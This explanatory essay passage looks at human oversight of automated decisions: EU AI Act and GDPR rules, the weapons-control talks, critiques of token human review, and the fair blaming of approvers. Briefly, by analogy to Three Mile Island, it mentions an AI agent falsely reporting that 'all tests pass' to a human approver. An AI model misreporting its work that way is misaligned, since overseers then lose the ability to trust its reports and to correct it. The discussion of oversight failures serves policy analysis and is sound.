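Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require an approval gate, since a system can comply if a person monitors it and can step in. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example from camera images of their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions in policing, migration and border control.

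The article puts these duties on the companies and public bodies involved rather than on the overseer. The provider must make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gives a recruiter two seconds per applicant could therefore be breaking the law even if the recruiter never complains.

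None of these duties apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes human oversight works without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires. The delay gives technical standards bodies more time to fill that gap.

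### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

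The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so having a clerk at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the decision outside the rule.

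No comparable international agreement covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing rules, *The Science Diplomat* reported. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

One difficulty is deciding what human control should mean. A commander could approve each target, or approve in advance the area, the time and the kinds of target that a weapon may attack. The first is an approval gate. The second is a standing rule, which the weapon applies to situations the commander hasn't seen. Manheim and Homewood note that even having a person in the loop doesn't prevent the mistaken use of such weapons. An operator asked to approve a target with only a few seconds and a blurred image may have little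 basis for refusing.

### Whether oversight duties protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

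Green cites evidence that people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and may follow bad advice or override good advice. A policy that relies on their judgment therefore offers little protection. It also makes a faulty system easier to adopt, because an agency can answer every concern by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

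Cigna's bulk denials fit this pattern, since doctors signed off on them after spending barely a second on each claim. Manheim and Homewood similarly describe people whose role is to "check a box" in a process that isn't designed to respect their judgment.

One reply is that such cases count only against badly designed oversight. Manheim and Homewood think a person in the loop can provide effective control if the system is designed for that purpose and someone makes a substantive argument that it works. Removing the duty could also leave people worse off. An applicant whom a machine wrongly rejects needs someone with the power to correct the mistake, even if that person would have missed it without a complaint.

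Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that any human oversight would work. The public could then review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The main approval would then apply to adopting the system rather than to each individual decision, much like a release gate. Reviewers would have more time and better evidence, but they would face the problems of any release decision, including faults that appear only in use. A public body would therefore still need a way to correct individual decisions afterwards.

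### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

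One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. An approver who relies on an agent's false report that "all tests pass" is in a similar position.

Elish relies on case histories, which can't show how often this happens, and sometimes the person is at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety management and its failure to guard against driver complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty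 to endangerment. The driver could have put the phone away, but had no say over how Uber ran its tests.

### What would make responsibility fair

Sterz and colleagues argue that an approver can fairly be blamed only if they have the power to refuse, enough information, and enough self-control to use both. In practice, the approver also needs a manageable number of requests and protection from punishment for reasonable refusals. The company should keep a copy of exactly what the approver saw, because an investigator who knows the outcome can easily find a warning that nobody could have been expected to notice.

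Comparing the approver with other competent people also helps in assigning responsibility. More than 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If an employee makes the same mistake under the same conditions, the employer had good reason to expect it, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever relied on that gate. The fair comparison is with people making a reasonable effort. A safety driver who looked at a phone would not be excused even if most others did the same, because each could have chosen not to.

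By this standard, the executives who approve a model's release are easier to hold responsible than an employee who answers sixty permission requests in an afternoon. The executives can order more tests, postpone the launch and hire people to challenge the evidence. They may not be able to foresee some harms, but they can refuse to release a model when they know too little about it.

Outsiders also need to know who decided. Anthropic's policy names two positions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, while *Path to Astra* attributes the judgment about GPT-6 Astra only to "we". Anthropic must also share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. If its executives later claimed that nobody had told them about a risk, some of those employees could check that claim.
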